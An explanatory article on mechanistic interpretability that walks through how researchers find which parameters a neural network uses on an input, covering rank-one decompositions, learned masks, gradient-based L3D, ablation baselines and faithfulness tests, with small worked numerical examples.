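# Finding the few parameters a neural network uses on a given input by ablation

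## What it means for a network to use a parameter on an input

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many learned numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers step by step on many examples until the function does its task well enough, and after that they usually stay fixed. Most of them are stored in rectangular tables called weight matrices. A language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. It can have millions to trillions of parameters.

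Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out which computations a network's parameters carry out. One line of work starts from the idea that a trained network does not need all of its parameters for any one input. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that has stored, somewhere in its weights, the fact that the sky is blue. Deleting that part of the weights should change the output on a text about the sky, but not on a text where the fact plays no role. This kind of deletion is called ablation. Researchers remove part of a network, fully or partly, and measure what happens to the output.

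Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) state in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that they assume a network has such separable parts, because a network that used everything on every input could not be split into working units. Their measurements on a small language model fit this assumption, with about 2% of the pieces they found in use at a typical token, but that figure means little until "pieces" and "in use" are defined.

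### The parts of a small transformer

Most current language models are transformers. One example is the model that Bushnaq and colleagues took apart, which has four layers and about 67 million parameters. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of 50,277 entries. The embedding matrix holds a vector of 768 numbers for each entry, and the model starts by looking up the vector of each token. All the numbers it computes after that are activations, which change with the input while the parameters stay the same. *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, a post by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind much of this work, compares parameters to a program's source code and activations to its runtime variables.

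Each token position has a vector of 768 activations, called the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described it in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes to it by multiplying the layer's result by another matrix and adding the product to the stream. The final vector is therefore the embedding plus everything the layers have added. Rescaling between layers complicates this somewhat, but for a fixed input it mostly just changes the size of the contributions.

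A layer has an attention part and an MLP part (short for multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones, and it uses four matrices:

- The query matrix turns the stream at the current position into a query vector, and the key matrix turns the stream at each position the model can attend to into a key vector. The better a query and a key match, the more attention that position gets.
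- The value matrix computes what each of these positions has to pass on. The model averages these value vectors, weighted by attention, and the output matrix maps the average back into the stream.

Attention layers do this several times in parallel, in units called heads. The example model has six per layer.

The MLP works on each position separately. Its up matrix turns the 768 numbers of the stream into 3,072, one for each neuron. A nonlinear function then acts on each neuron's number. The simplest, ReLU, leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The down matrix turns the 3,072 results back into 768 numbers, which the MLP adds to the stream. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes a common view in which each neuron has a key, its weights in the up matrix, and a value, its weights in the down matrix. The more closely the stream matches the key, the more of the value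 the neuron adds to the stream.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to 1.

The model has four layers, each with four attention matrices and two MLP matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed these 24 matrices, which hold about 28 million parameters in total. The other 39 million or so parameters are in the embedding table, which the model also uses for unembedding.

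### Two ways to sit idle

Bushnaq and colleagues describe two ways a parameter can do nothing. One depends on the direction of the incoming activations. Multiplying a matrix by an activation vector measures how far the vector points along certain directions. If part of the weights measures a direction orthogonal (at right angles) to the activations, the measurement is zero and that part adds nothing.

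A parameter can also go unused because of the nonlinearity. Suppose the weights do respond to the activations, but they feed a ReLU neuron whose total input is negative. The neuron outputs zero whether that total is −1 or −50, so small changes to the weights before it have no effect. The neuron's weights in the down matrix also have no effect, since they are multiplied by zero.

Both descriptions are idealized. Activations in a real model are rarely at exactly right angles to a given direction. The example model also uses GELU instead of ReLU, and GELU is smoother and gives small nonzero values for mildly negative inputs. A parameter can therefore be more or less idle, so finding idle parameters requires a measure of how much ablating them changes the output and a threshold for how much change is too much.

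### A two-by-two example

The most important pieces in this line of work are rank-one matrices. A rank-one matrix is the product of two vectors, a write vector U and a read vector V, where the entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of U times the j-th number of V. The matrix takes the dot product of V with the incoming activations and multiplies U by the result, so its output always lies along U.

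Take the matrix W with rows (3, 1) and (4, −2). It is the sum of two rank-one pieces:

- Piece A has U = (2, 1) and V = (1, 1), which gives the rows (2, 2) and (1, 1).
- Piece B has U = (1, 3) and V = (1, −1), which gives the rows (1, −1) and (3, −3).

| Input | Piece A adds | Piece B adds | Output of W |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (4, 2) | (0, 0) | (4, 2) |
| (1, −1) | (0, 0) | (2, 6) | (2, 6) |
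| (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (1, 3) | (3, 4) |

The network needs only piece A on the input (1, 1), because that input is orthogonal to B's read vector. It needs only piece B on (1, −1), which is orthogonal to A's read vector, and it needs both pieces on (1, 0).

None of this is visible in the individual entries of W. All four entries matter on the input (1, 1). For example, setting the top-left 3 to zero drops the first output from 4 to 1. So the network uses every entry of the matrix on this input, but only half of the pieces.

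The count also depends on how W is split. W is equally the sum of its two columns, each padded with zeros, which are also rank-one pieces. With that split, the network needs both pieces on (1, 1) and one on (1, 0). Which split is better depends on which inputs the network receives.

### Ablation, necessity and sufficiency

Ablating a piece means multiplying it by a number between 0 and 1, called its mask. A mask of 0 removes the piece completely, a mask of 1 leaves it unchanged, and anything in between partially ablates it.

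It is easy to confuse whether a piece is necessary for a behaviour with whether it is sufficient. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls a component necessary if removing it makes the behaviour disappear, and sufficient if the behaviour occurs when only that component is active. On the input (1, 1), piece A is both, because the output falls from (4, 2) to (0, 0) without it, and piece A alone gives (4, 2).

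A part of a network can be sufficient without being necessary. If either of two parts can do the same job alone, each is sufficient and neither is necessary, so ablating them one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters. A part can also be necessary but fall far short of producing the output alone. A good account of what the network uses on an input must therefore identify a set of parts that is both necessary and sufficient as a whole.

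### Active parts and parts that matter

Now suppose two ReLU neurons follow the matrix W. On the input (−1, −1), piece A is strongly active and contributes (−4, −2), but both neurons output zero with or without it. The output therefore does not depend on piece A for this input.

Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish these two things with two measurements. They call a rank-one piece of one weight matrix a "subcomponent". Subcomponent activation is the dot product of V with the incoming activations, multiplied by the length of U. The length is included because the scale of V alone is arbitrary; doubling V and halving U leaves the piece unchanged. For piece A on (−1, −1), the activation is about −4.5. Causal importance is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far one can ablate the piece on this token without changing the model's final output. For piece A on (−1, −1), it is 0, meaning the piece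 can be ablated completely.

A language model probably has many more active pieces than important ones. Networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions, on directions that partly overlap (superposition), so activations will often match a read vector a little by accident. Later parts of the network can also suppress an effect that was strong where it arose. For example, attention can weight two positions differently even when their value vectors are the same. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives the phrase "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", where the second "bank" probably matters more than the first for the word "manager". A piece of the value matrix could then be equally active at both positions but matter mostly at one.

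A piece of the network can affect the output even when the neurons it feeds are silent. On the input (−3, −5), piece A contributes (−16, −8) and piece B contributes (2, 6). The sum is (−14, −2), so both neurons stay off. Removing piece B changes nothing, but removing piece A leaves the neurons with (2, 6) and switches them on. The output depends on piece A because it keeps the neurons silent. Removing both pieces leaves the neurons off, so the result depends on which combination of pieces one ablates. An ablation measures what a piece does given everything else that is present. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* makes the general point that ablations are "not truly causal", because interactions within the model affect them.

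### Measuring the change in a prediction

A language model outputs a list of probabilities, and there are two common ways to score that list. Cross-entropy compares the prediction with the real text. It is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens, so lower is better. The example model scores 2.71 on text held back from training, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 1 in 15 for the correct token.

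Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two predictions with each other. If P is the original model's distribution and Q is the ablated model's, then

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x)),

with the sum running over all tokens x in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

Suppose a model has only three possible next tokens after "The sky is", and gives "blue" a probability of 0.7, "grey" 0.2 and "falling" 0.1. An ablation changes these to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The KL divergence between the original and ablated distributions is about 0.085 (with natural logarithms). If the next token in the text is "blue", cross-entropy rises from 0.36 to 0.69, and the ablation looks harmful. If it is "falling", cross-entropy drops from 2.30 to 1.61, and the ablation looks like an improvement. But the model's behaviour changed by the same amount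 in both cases, so KL divergence is the better measure for finding which parameters the model used. Bushnaq and colleagues train with it. Cross-entropy is still useful for judging how well the ablated model predicts text.

### Why "subset" is a loose word

People in this field often speak of the subset of parameters that a network uses on an input. Bushnaq and colleagues do too, though they note in a footnote that they mean it loosely. All the parameters of a network can be written as one long row of numbers, which is a point in parameter space, a space with one dimension per parameter. For the small matrix above, the row is (3, 1, 4, −2), which is the sum of (2, 2, 1, 1) for piece A and (1, −1, 3, −3) for piece B. Each piece is a direction in this space and involves all four entries, whereas a literal subset would keep some entries and discard the others.

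Ablating piece A by half changes every entry of the network, to (2, 0, 3.5, −2.5), but the output on the input (1, −1) is still exactly (2, 6). Similarly, in the example model, a rank-one piece of an MLP up matrix takes only 3,840 numbers to write down (3,072 for U and 768 for V), but ablating it can change all 2.4 million entries of the matrix. A mechanism can also span several matrices. Braun and colleagues expect that a fact like the colour of the sky may involve many neurons in several layers and still be one direction in parameter space.

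The task is to split a trained network's weights into pieces that add up to the original weights, and to find the smallest set of pieces that accounts for the output on a given input. These pieces have to reproduce the output when the others are removed. We also need evidence that the others don't matter on this input, preferably for any combination of them and any degree of removal.

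## Choosing the parts of the network to ablate

Researchers have to choose the pieces before they ablate anything, and most choices are ways of writing the weights as a sum. The matrix W with rows (3, 1) and (4, −2) is the sum of pieces A and B, but it is also the sum of four matrices that each keep one entry of W and set the rest to zero. If the pieces match the units the network computes with, most of them will be idle on any one input; otherwise, nearly all of them will seem necessary. The choice also affects how much computation is needed, because some kinds of piece come with the architecture and others take a long training run to find.

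### Single weights

The smallest part to ablate is one entry of one weight matrix. The example model has about 28 million entries in its 24 decomposed matrices. Removing one usually changes very little, and there are far too many combinations to try.

Around 2020, researchers began to let training choose the combination. They keep the trained weights fixed and give each weight a learnable score s, which determines its mask m:

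m = σ((s + noise) / τ)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and τ is a small number that pushes most masks close to 0 or 1. The network then does its task with every weight multiplied by its mask. The training loss is the error on the task plus a penalty for the number of weights kept, so a weight's score falls unless removing the weight would raise the error by more than it lowers the penalty. Because m changes smoothly with s, gradient descent can adjust millions of scores at once. After training, the researcher rounds each mask to 0 or 1, and the weights with mask 1 are the subnetwork.

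Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) used such masks in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* to find the weights a network uses for one part of its task, for example addition in a network that can both add and multiply. They found that common networks often don't reuse the same weights when the same operation comes up in a different place. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) applied the idea to the language model BERT in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*. The usual test of whether a model encodes, say, parts of speech is to train a small extra network on its activations, but the extra network may learn the task itself. Cao and colleagues instead searched for a subnetwork of BERT that does the task. Their subnetworks scored higher than the extra networks on the trained BERT and lower on a BERT with random weights, which is desirable in a test of what the model has learned.

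These methods find one subset per task rather than one per input. Training fits the scores to all the examples at once, so a weight stays if enough of them need it. If half the inputs are (1, 1) and half are (1, −1), the mask for W has to work for both, even though each needs only one of the two pieces. One could train a new set of masks for each input, but with 28 million masks to set and only one output to match, many different subsets would probably fit, some by luck. Critics have also argued that mask-based subnetworks can be unfaithful even for a whole task, reaching the right output in a different way from the full network.

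Another option is to train a network whose weights are mostly zero. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, and in their sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has just a few connections, so a single weight accounts for much more of what the neuron does.

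Researchers tested sparse models on small Python tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they learned masks that select which neurons and other channels to keep, and replaced the activations of the rest with their averages. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models that predict text equally well. Some are small enough to examine one connection at a time, and researchers have since begun to label individual weights in such models.

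Sparsity made the models less capable, though larger models reduced the trade-off. Gao and colleagues had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. The method also doesn't directly show which parameters an existing network uses, because the weight-sparse model is a different network. They report early experiments that link a sparse model to an existing dense one, but for now the method mostly explains models built to be interpretable. Like the earlier subnetworks, its circuits are specific to a task rather than to a single input.

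### Neurons and attention heads

The architecture also defines neurons and heads, and there are far fewer of them. The example model has 12,288 neurons and 24 heads. A neuron's weights are one row of the up matrix and one column of the down matrix, each of which is a rank-one piece. Neurons also have an advantage over most other rank-one pieces, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron's number separately. When a neuron outputs zero, its column in the down matrix contributes nothing, whatever the other neurons output.

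One problem with ablating whole neurons is that a neuron can have several functions. InceptionV1, an image-recognition model from 2014, has a neuron that fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. If its two functions are unrelated, ablating the neuron would damage both, and counting the whole neuron as used on a photo of a cat would include weights that matter only for cars.

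A computation can also be spread over several units. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the pieces they learned in attention layers typically span more than one head, including those behind attention to the previous token. If several heads each perform part of a computation, removing any one of them changes the output only a little, so testing one head at a time makes them all look minor. Heads are also large units. Each head in the example model has 128 rows of the query, key and value matrices, which can hold up to 128 rank-one pieces per matrix, so finding that a head matters leaves open which of its parameters the network uses.

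In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued that the first problem is much smaller than most people in the field believed. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi quotes his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* at length, including figures from a preliminary audit of the open language model Qwen3-32B. If a neuron's value can be positive or negative, the audit counts each side as a separate "neuron pole", because the two sides may have different jobs. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

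He also went back to GPT-2 XL, an older model with 307,200 neurons. According to the Hindustan Times, he interpreted only 1.7% of them in 2023, but now thinks that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have just one main meaning. The sample's margin of error is about four percentage points, which is small compared with the uncertainty over what counts as one meaning.

Cammarata explains neurons that look polysemantic by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron first learns to detect one thing and then related things. For example, a language neuron began with "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He now reads the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* adds that pointed flames and fox faces also activate the neuron, and that round shapes have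 the opposite effect. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a 30 October revision of the essay clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The definition matters because Cammarata recommends treating a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, since they are probably similar as far as the network is concerned. Under that rule, more neurons will count as having one job even if the network hasn't changed. Mowshowitz, writing in thezvi, also warns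 against reading the figures as a like-for-like jump from 1.7% to 90%, because they come from different models and the earlier figure relied on much weaker tools.

Nanda also worries, in the Hindustan Times, that one can understand part of what a neuron does without any guarantee of a complete picture, since its role may depend on which other neurons fire with it. This matters a lot for ablation, because "detects V shapes" describes what activates a neuron, not whether the output for a given image depends on it.

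Counting how many neurons a model needs gives a more direct argument for using them. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions. On that basis, they use gradients to trace circuits through neurons. If the result holds generally, a researcher can get sparse parts for the MLPs without training anything. But this result and Cammarata's audit cover only MLP neurons, and a third of the decomposed weights in the example model are in attention layers.

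### Directions found from gradients

One can also look for directions in parameter space that matter for some inputs and not for others, instead of using the units of the architecture. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) proposed a gradient-based method for finding them, called L3D. Large models have many different parameter settings that fit the training data equally well, so one can move the weights in many directions without much effect. Chrisman and colleagues reasoned that there should be even more such directions for a small group of inputs.

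L3D calls each direction it learns a subnetwork. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on an input. Pick another input at random and use its output as a reference.
2. Measure the divergence D between the two outputs, with KL divergence if the model outputs probabilities. Compute the gradient of D, which has one number per parameter, giving the rate at which D changes when that parameter changes slightly.
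3. Multiply the gradient by a learned matrix V_in, which gives one number per subnetwork.
4. Keep the largest of these numbers (ignoring their signs) and set the rest to zero. A setting of k = 0.1 keeps the top 10% across a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can have more subnetworks than others.
5. Multiply the result by a second learned matrix, V_out, to turn it back into a gradient, and compare this with the original. Training adjusts both matrices to make the difference as small as possible.

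In one line, where ∇D is the gradient and Λ is the selection in step 4:

∇D ≈ V_out Λ V_in ∇D

Each column of V_out is a subnetwork. A full matrix with a row for every parameter would take a lot of memory, so Chrisman and colleagues store the subnetworks in low-rank form.

L3D therefore decomposes gradients rather than weights, which makes a difference even for the small matrix W. On the input (1, 1), W outputs (4, 2). If the reference is (2, 6), its output on (1, −1), and the divergence is squared error, then the error is 20 and its gradient is the matrix with rows (4, 4) and (−8, −8). This gradient has rank one and the same read vector as piece A, (1, 1). Its write vector is a multiple of (1, −2), which comes from the difference between the two outputs and is at right angles to A's write vector, (2, 1). Shrinking piece A a little would therefore change the output but, to a first approximation,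 not its distance from this reference. Because a piece that matters can go undetected with a single reference, Chrisman and colleagues average over many references to measure a subnetwork's impact on an input more robustly.

Chrisman and colleagues first tested L3D on a toy network that compresses five input features into two hidden dimensions and then reconstructs them. Each of the five subnetworks they found handles one feature, and its directions are almost exactly parallel to the true ones. The reconstruction error was still 19%, which they attribute to interference between features that are active at the same time. Moving the weights along one subnetwork mostly affected inputs containing its feature, and a large enough move could turn off the computation for that feature. They also tested harder toy models, whose circuits shared weights, had higher rank or computed squares, and they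 report that L3D recovered the known subnetworks almost perfectly in most of these tests.

They also applied L3D to a real transformer and an image network. They present these results as preliminary and claim that the method could find interpretable and relevant circuits in these networks. This is much weaker evidence than the toy results, because a real transformer has no known true subnetworks to compare with.

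The main weakness of a gradient is that it only describes the effect of very small changes. On the input (−3, −5), both ReLU neurons after W are off, so slightly changing any weight has no effect and the gradient is zero. By this measure the network uses nothing on this input, although removing piece A would switch both neurons on. L3D also has no natural equivalent of removal, because its directions are not parts that add up to the weights. One can move the model along a direction by a chosen amount, but Chrisman and colleagues note that switching off a computation this way is harder in more complex models.

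They defend using gradients on the grounds that gradient-based estimates often predict the effects of larger changes well in current models. Two of the three were soon more critical. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (June 2025), Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey wrote that gradient-based attributions are often poor approximations of causal importance and sometimes fail basic sanity checks. Both claims can be true, depending on the model and the size of the change, but completely removing a piece is rarely a small change.

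### From whole parameter vectors to rank-one pieces

APD, the method that Braun and colleagues published in January 2025, splits the network's weights into components. Each component is a vector with a number for every weight in the network, and the components add up to the target model's weights. This fits the idea of a mechanism well, because a component can involve any number of matrices and layers. Training favours simple components by penalizing those of high rank.

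The problem is memory, because each component is as large as the original network. For the example model's 24 matrices, each component would need about 28.3 million numbers, so 10,000 components would need 283 billion. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues call this wasteful if most components have low rank and involve only a few layers, because nearly all those numbers would describe zeros or simple patterns.

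SPD instead splits each weight matrix separately into C rank-one subcomponents:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … + U_C V_Cᵀ

Each U has one number per row of W, and each V has one per column. The ᵀ turns V from a column into a row, so that U times Vᵀ is a matrix the same size as W. If we put all the write vectors side by side as the columns of one matrix, U, and all the read vectors as the columns of another, V, we can shorten the sum to W ≈ UVᵀ. For the small matrix, U has rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), and Vᵀ has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their product has rows (2 + 1, 2 − 1) and (1 + 3, 1 − 3), which is W. We write ≈ because training has to find the pieces, and their sum may differ slightly from W.

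Storing a rank-one piece of an attention matrix in the example model takes 1,536 numbers, and storing one of an MLP matrix takes 3,840. Even a mechanism with one such piece in each of the 24 matrices would need only 55,296 numbers, 512 times fewer than a full parameter vector. It needs fewer because each piece is restricted to rank one, while a full-size APD component can have any rank in each matrix. A mechanism of higher rank can still be written as several rank-one pieces, and it takes only as many numbers as those pieces require.

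C can be larger than the number of rows or columns in the matrix. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to write any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, never needs more pieces than the matrix has rows, but more pieces can be useful when the network stores features in superposition. For example, the first matrix of the toy network with five features and two hidden dimensions has two rows and five columns, and each column is the direction in which the network stores one feature. Singular value decomposition would give at most two pieces, and each would generally mix all five features, so an input with one active feature would usually need both. If each column is its own piece, there are five pieces, but the same input needs only one.

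The matrix that restores the features also needs five pieces, and their read vectors overlap. If the five directions are evenly spaced like the spokes of a wheel, neighbouring ones are 72 degrees apart, and a read vector picks up about 31% of the signal from the feature next to it. This makes the piece active, but the output doesn't depend on it if the ReLU at the output suppresses that small signal. Bushnaq and colleagues compare their method, VPD, to a singular value decomposition with more pieces than usual, in which the pieces are parts of the matrix with similar effects later in the network. Singular value decomposition uses only the matrix, so a later ReLU doesn't affect its result.

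Rank-one pieces also include several of the other units as special cases. A single weight is a rank-one matrix whose U and V have one nonzero entry each. A neuron's row of the up matrix is a rank-one matrix whose U has a single nonzero entry. If neurons are the right units for MLPs, training can in principle find them, and if an attention computation is spread over several heads, one U can have entries in all of them. But many different sets of pieces add up to the same W, so whether a decomposition is good depends on how its pieces behave when ablated.

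SPD does not split up the biases, which are learned constants that many networks add after multiplying by a matrix. For simplicity, the SPD paper treats them as a component that is active on every input, though one could fold them into the weight matrices as an extra column.

### Putting the pieces back together

A subcomponent is a parameter vector for the whole network that is zero outside one matrix. Adding several subcomponents gives a component that can span layers and have any rank, much like one from APD, but without having to store all the zeros. The SPD paper used groups chosen by eye, because the right groups were obvious in its toy models. They aren't obvious in language models, so Bushnaq and colleagues introduced an explicit method for clustering subcomponents in 2026. They rarely used it, because they found that most subcomponents made sense without clustering.

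The choice between ablating subcomponents and ablating whole components can change which parameters appear to be used. A fact stored across three layers will appear as at least three subcomponents, so the number of subcomponents in use is not the number of mechanisms in use. Two subcomponents may also cancel each other out on some input, with one adding a vector to the residual stream and the other subtracting it. Removing either one alone changes the output, but removing both together does not, so they count as used only if they are treated as separate subcomponents.

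| Unit | What it can capture | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single weight | One connection; with learned masks, the weights behind a task | Nothing to find the units, but one mask per weight; sparse models need new training | In dense models, one computation uses very many weights |
| Neuron or head | One nonlinear unit of an MLP, or one attention pattern | None to find the units | Can have several jobs, and a computation can span several units |
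| Direction from gradients | Changes to the weights that affect only some inputs, across layers | Learning two large matrices, in compressed form | Describes small changes, and the directions don't add up to the weights |
| Rank-one subcomponent | One read direction and one write direction in a matrix, including in superposition | Two vectors per piece, plus training | Covers only part of a mechanism that spans several matrices or ranks |
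| Whole component | A mechanism of any rank across any number of matrices | As much memory as the whole network per component in APD; much less if built from subcomponents | Too expensive to learn directly, and otherwise depends on how one groups the pieces |

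## Deciding which ablations a part must survive

After splitting a network into parts, researchers have to decide what to replace each removed part with and which parts to remove together. Both decisions can change which parts seem to matter.

### What goes in the place of an activation

Most ablation studies remove activations rather than weights. Later layers expect a value from every neuron and every head, so the researcher has to supply one. There are several common choices:

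- Zero ablation sets the value to 0.
- Mean ablation uses the part's average value over many inputs.
- Resample ablation uses the value the part had on another input, picked at random.
- Counterfactual ablation uses the value from a closely matched input, such as the same sentence with different names.

These choices can give very different results, because the replacement can do damage of its own. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls this damage spoofing and distinguishes it from deletion, the loss of information that later layers needed. Only the damage from deletion measures how much the model needed the part. A spoofed value may make the model treat the input as if it were a different one. It may also contradict what the rest of the network has computed, in a way that never happened during training, and later layers may then produce nonsense.

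Their solution is optimal ablation, which uses the constant that does the least damage on average over the inputs of a task:

a* = the constant a that minimizes E[L(M(x, a), M(x))]

Here M(x) is the model's normal output on the input x, M(x, a) is its output when the part has the value a, L measures the difference between the two, and E is the average over inputs. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

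Suppose a neuron's value is 0 on half of the inputs and 10 on the other half, and the next layer outputs only the amount by which this value exceeds 8. The normal output is then 0 or 2.

| Replacement | Output | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Zero: 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Mean: 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Resampled: 0 or 10 | 0 or 2, at random | 2 |
| Optimal: 9 | 1 | 1 |

No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower error than the best constant. A random replacement's error is an average of the errors of several constants, and an average can't be lower than its smallest term. The best constant also contains no information about the input, so Li and Janson attribute any error above that of the best constant to spoofing.

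They compared the methods on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, using sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". For the median attention head or MLP block, the optimal constant did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as the mean. Most of the damage the older methods measured on this task therefore came from the replacement. Optimal ablation also ranked the parts in nearly the same order as counterfactual ablation did (a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for zero ablation), without needing a matching sentence for every input.

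But optimal ablation can't find the parts that matter on a single input. If the task consists of just one input, the best constant is the value the part already had, and the ablation changes nothing. The method measures how much a part's variation across inputs matters for a task.

### What goes in the place of a weight

Removing a piece of the weights doesn't require a replacement activation. If we remove piece B from the matrix W of the earlier example, piece A remains, with rows (2, 2) and (1, 1). The same network can run with this weight matrix, and the layer outputs whatever the matrix gives for the input. Bushnaq and colleagues consider this an advantage of working with parameters, because nobody has to choose a baseline in activation space.

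Removing a rank-one piece of the weights still has the same effect as setting a number to zero, namely the dot product of the piece's read vector with the input. Setting a neuron to zero may give later layers a value they have never received, but here zero means that those weights are absent, which is the case we want to know about.

Mean ablation can make a piece that adds the same vector on every input look unimportant, because it leaves the piece's contribution in place. Removing the piece's weights takes that contribution away, and the output may collapse. Bushnaq and colleagues found a piece much like this in the last attention layer of the example model. It seems mainly to set the typical size of the activations, and removing it essentially destroyed the prediction they were studying. The piece gives later layers little information about the input, but the network still depends on it,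 so it belongs in an account of which parameters the network uses.

### Which parts to remove together

The simplest test removes one part at a time. Another removes all the supposedly unimportant parts at once and checks the output. APD trained its components with this second test, running the model again with only the few components that seemed most important for the input. A combination test is stricter because the output must stay the same when any combination of the unimportant parts is removed. The strictest version also includes removing each of them partially. Three small examples show how these tests can disagree.

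In the first example, part A adds 3 to the score of some next token and part B subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so both are unimportant under the all-together test. But removing only A lowers the score by 3 and removing only B raises it by 3, so both are important under a combination test.

Two parts that cancel out count as used only if we ablate them separately. Together they change the score by 3(m_A − m_B), where m_A and m_B are their masks, and this is always zero if both parts belong to one component with a single mask. One could object that such a pair does nothing worth explaining. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that testing subcomponents separately is stricter than testing whole components, and say it is unclear whether this causes substantial problems in practice.

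In the second example, the output is min(1, A + B), where parts A and B both have the value 1. Removing either part alone leaves the output at 1, so the one-at-a-time test makes both look unimportant, but removing both drops the output to 0. We can keep A and treat B as removable, or the other way round. Either choice passes even the strictest test, and the kept sets are the same size.

The smallest sufficient set is therefore not always unique, and the importance of a part depends on which other parts we keep. Partial removal allows even more solutions. For example, if neither mask falls below 0.5, the sum never falls below 1 and the output stays the same, so A and B could each have a causal importance of 0.5. A decomposition that lists A and omits B may correctly describe what suffices, but it doesn't show that the network ignores B.

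In the third example, only partial removal reveals the part's effect. Suppose the rest of the network supplies +1, a part adds −2, and the next step takes the absolute value of the sum. The output is 1 with or without the part, so a test that removes it completely detects no effect. If we remove half of it, the sum and the output are both 0. The part does affect the network's computation. If two ReLU neurons compute the absolute value, one for each sign, the part determines which of them is on.

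| Test | Ablated runs for n removable parts | +3 and −3 | min(1, A + B) | Absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | n | Both needed | Neither needed | Not needed |
| All together | 1 | Neither needed | One needed, either will do | Not needed |
| Every combination | Up to 2ⁿ | Both needed | One needed, either will do | Not needed |
| Every combination, with partial removal | Infinitely many | Both needed | One needed, or half of each | Needed |

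Bushnaq and colleagues adopt the last test as their ideal and call it mechanistic faithfulness. If a part is unimportant, it shouldn't matter whether we remove all, some or none of it. They doubt that subnetworks found with learned masks would pass, because those methods ablate with the learned masks themselves and so check only one setting.

### A decomposition that memorizes the answers

A decomposition can pass the all-together test perfectly without containing any information about how the network works, which is a worse problem than cancelling pairs. Bushnaq and colleagues show this with a made-up decomposition that has one component for every input. Each component consists of arbitrary weights that give the right output on its own input, and its importance is 1 on that input and 0 on all others. One more component, which is never important, makes up the difference between the sum of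 these components and the original weights.

Take a network that outputs 2x₁ + 3x₂, so its weights are (2, 3).

| Input | Correct output | Made-up component |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 5 | (5, 0) |
| (1, 2) | 8 | (0, 4) |
| (2, 1) | 7 | (0, 7) |

The leftover component is (−3, −8), which brings the total back to (2, 3). Each input needs only one component, which gives exactly the right output when all the others are removed. This decomposition is ideal by the all-together test, but it is a lookup table of the training data. None of its components resembles the network's weights, and they are no use for a new input such as (3, 1).

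It fails the combination test. On the input (1, 1), the component (0, 4) is supposed to be unimportant, so adding it to (5, 0) should not change the output. But the combined weights are (5, 4), and the output is 9 instead of 5. The components can pass only if each one also leaves the output unchanged on the inputs where it isn't important. This requirement makes it hard to break a general mechanism into many special-purpose ones.

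Real training could produce something similar. Bushnaq and colleagues say they could trivially get an almost perfect score on the all-together test by including it in the training loss, but that this wouldn't mean the decomposition had captured more of the network's computation. They also found a set of 14 subcomponents that gave the right prediction on one prompt when all the others were absent, but failed completely under stricter masks (a later section traces this prediction). Passing the all-together test shows that a set of parts can produce the output, but it is much weaker evidence that the network produces it that way.

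### Joining explanations of single inputs

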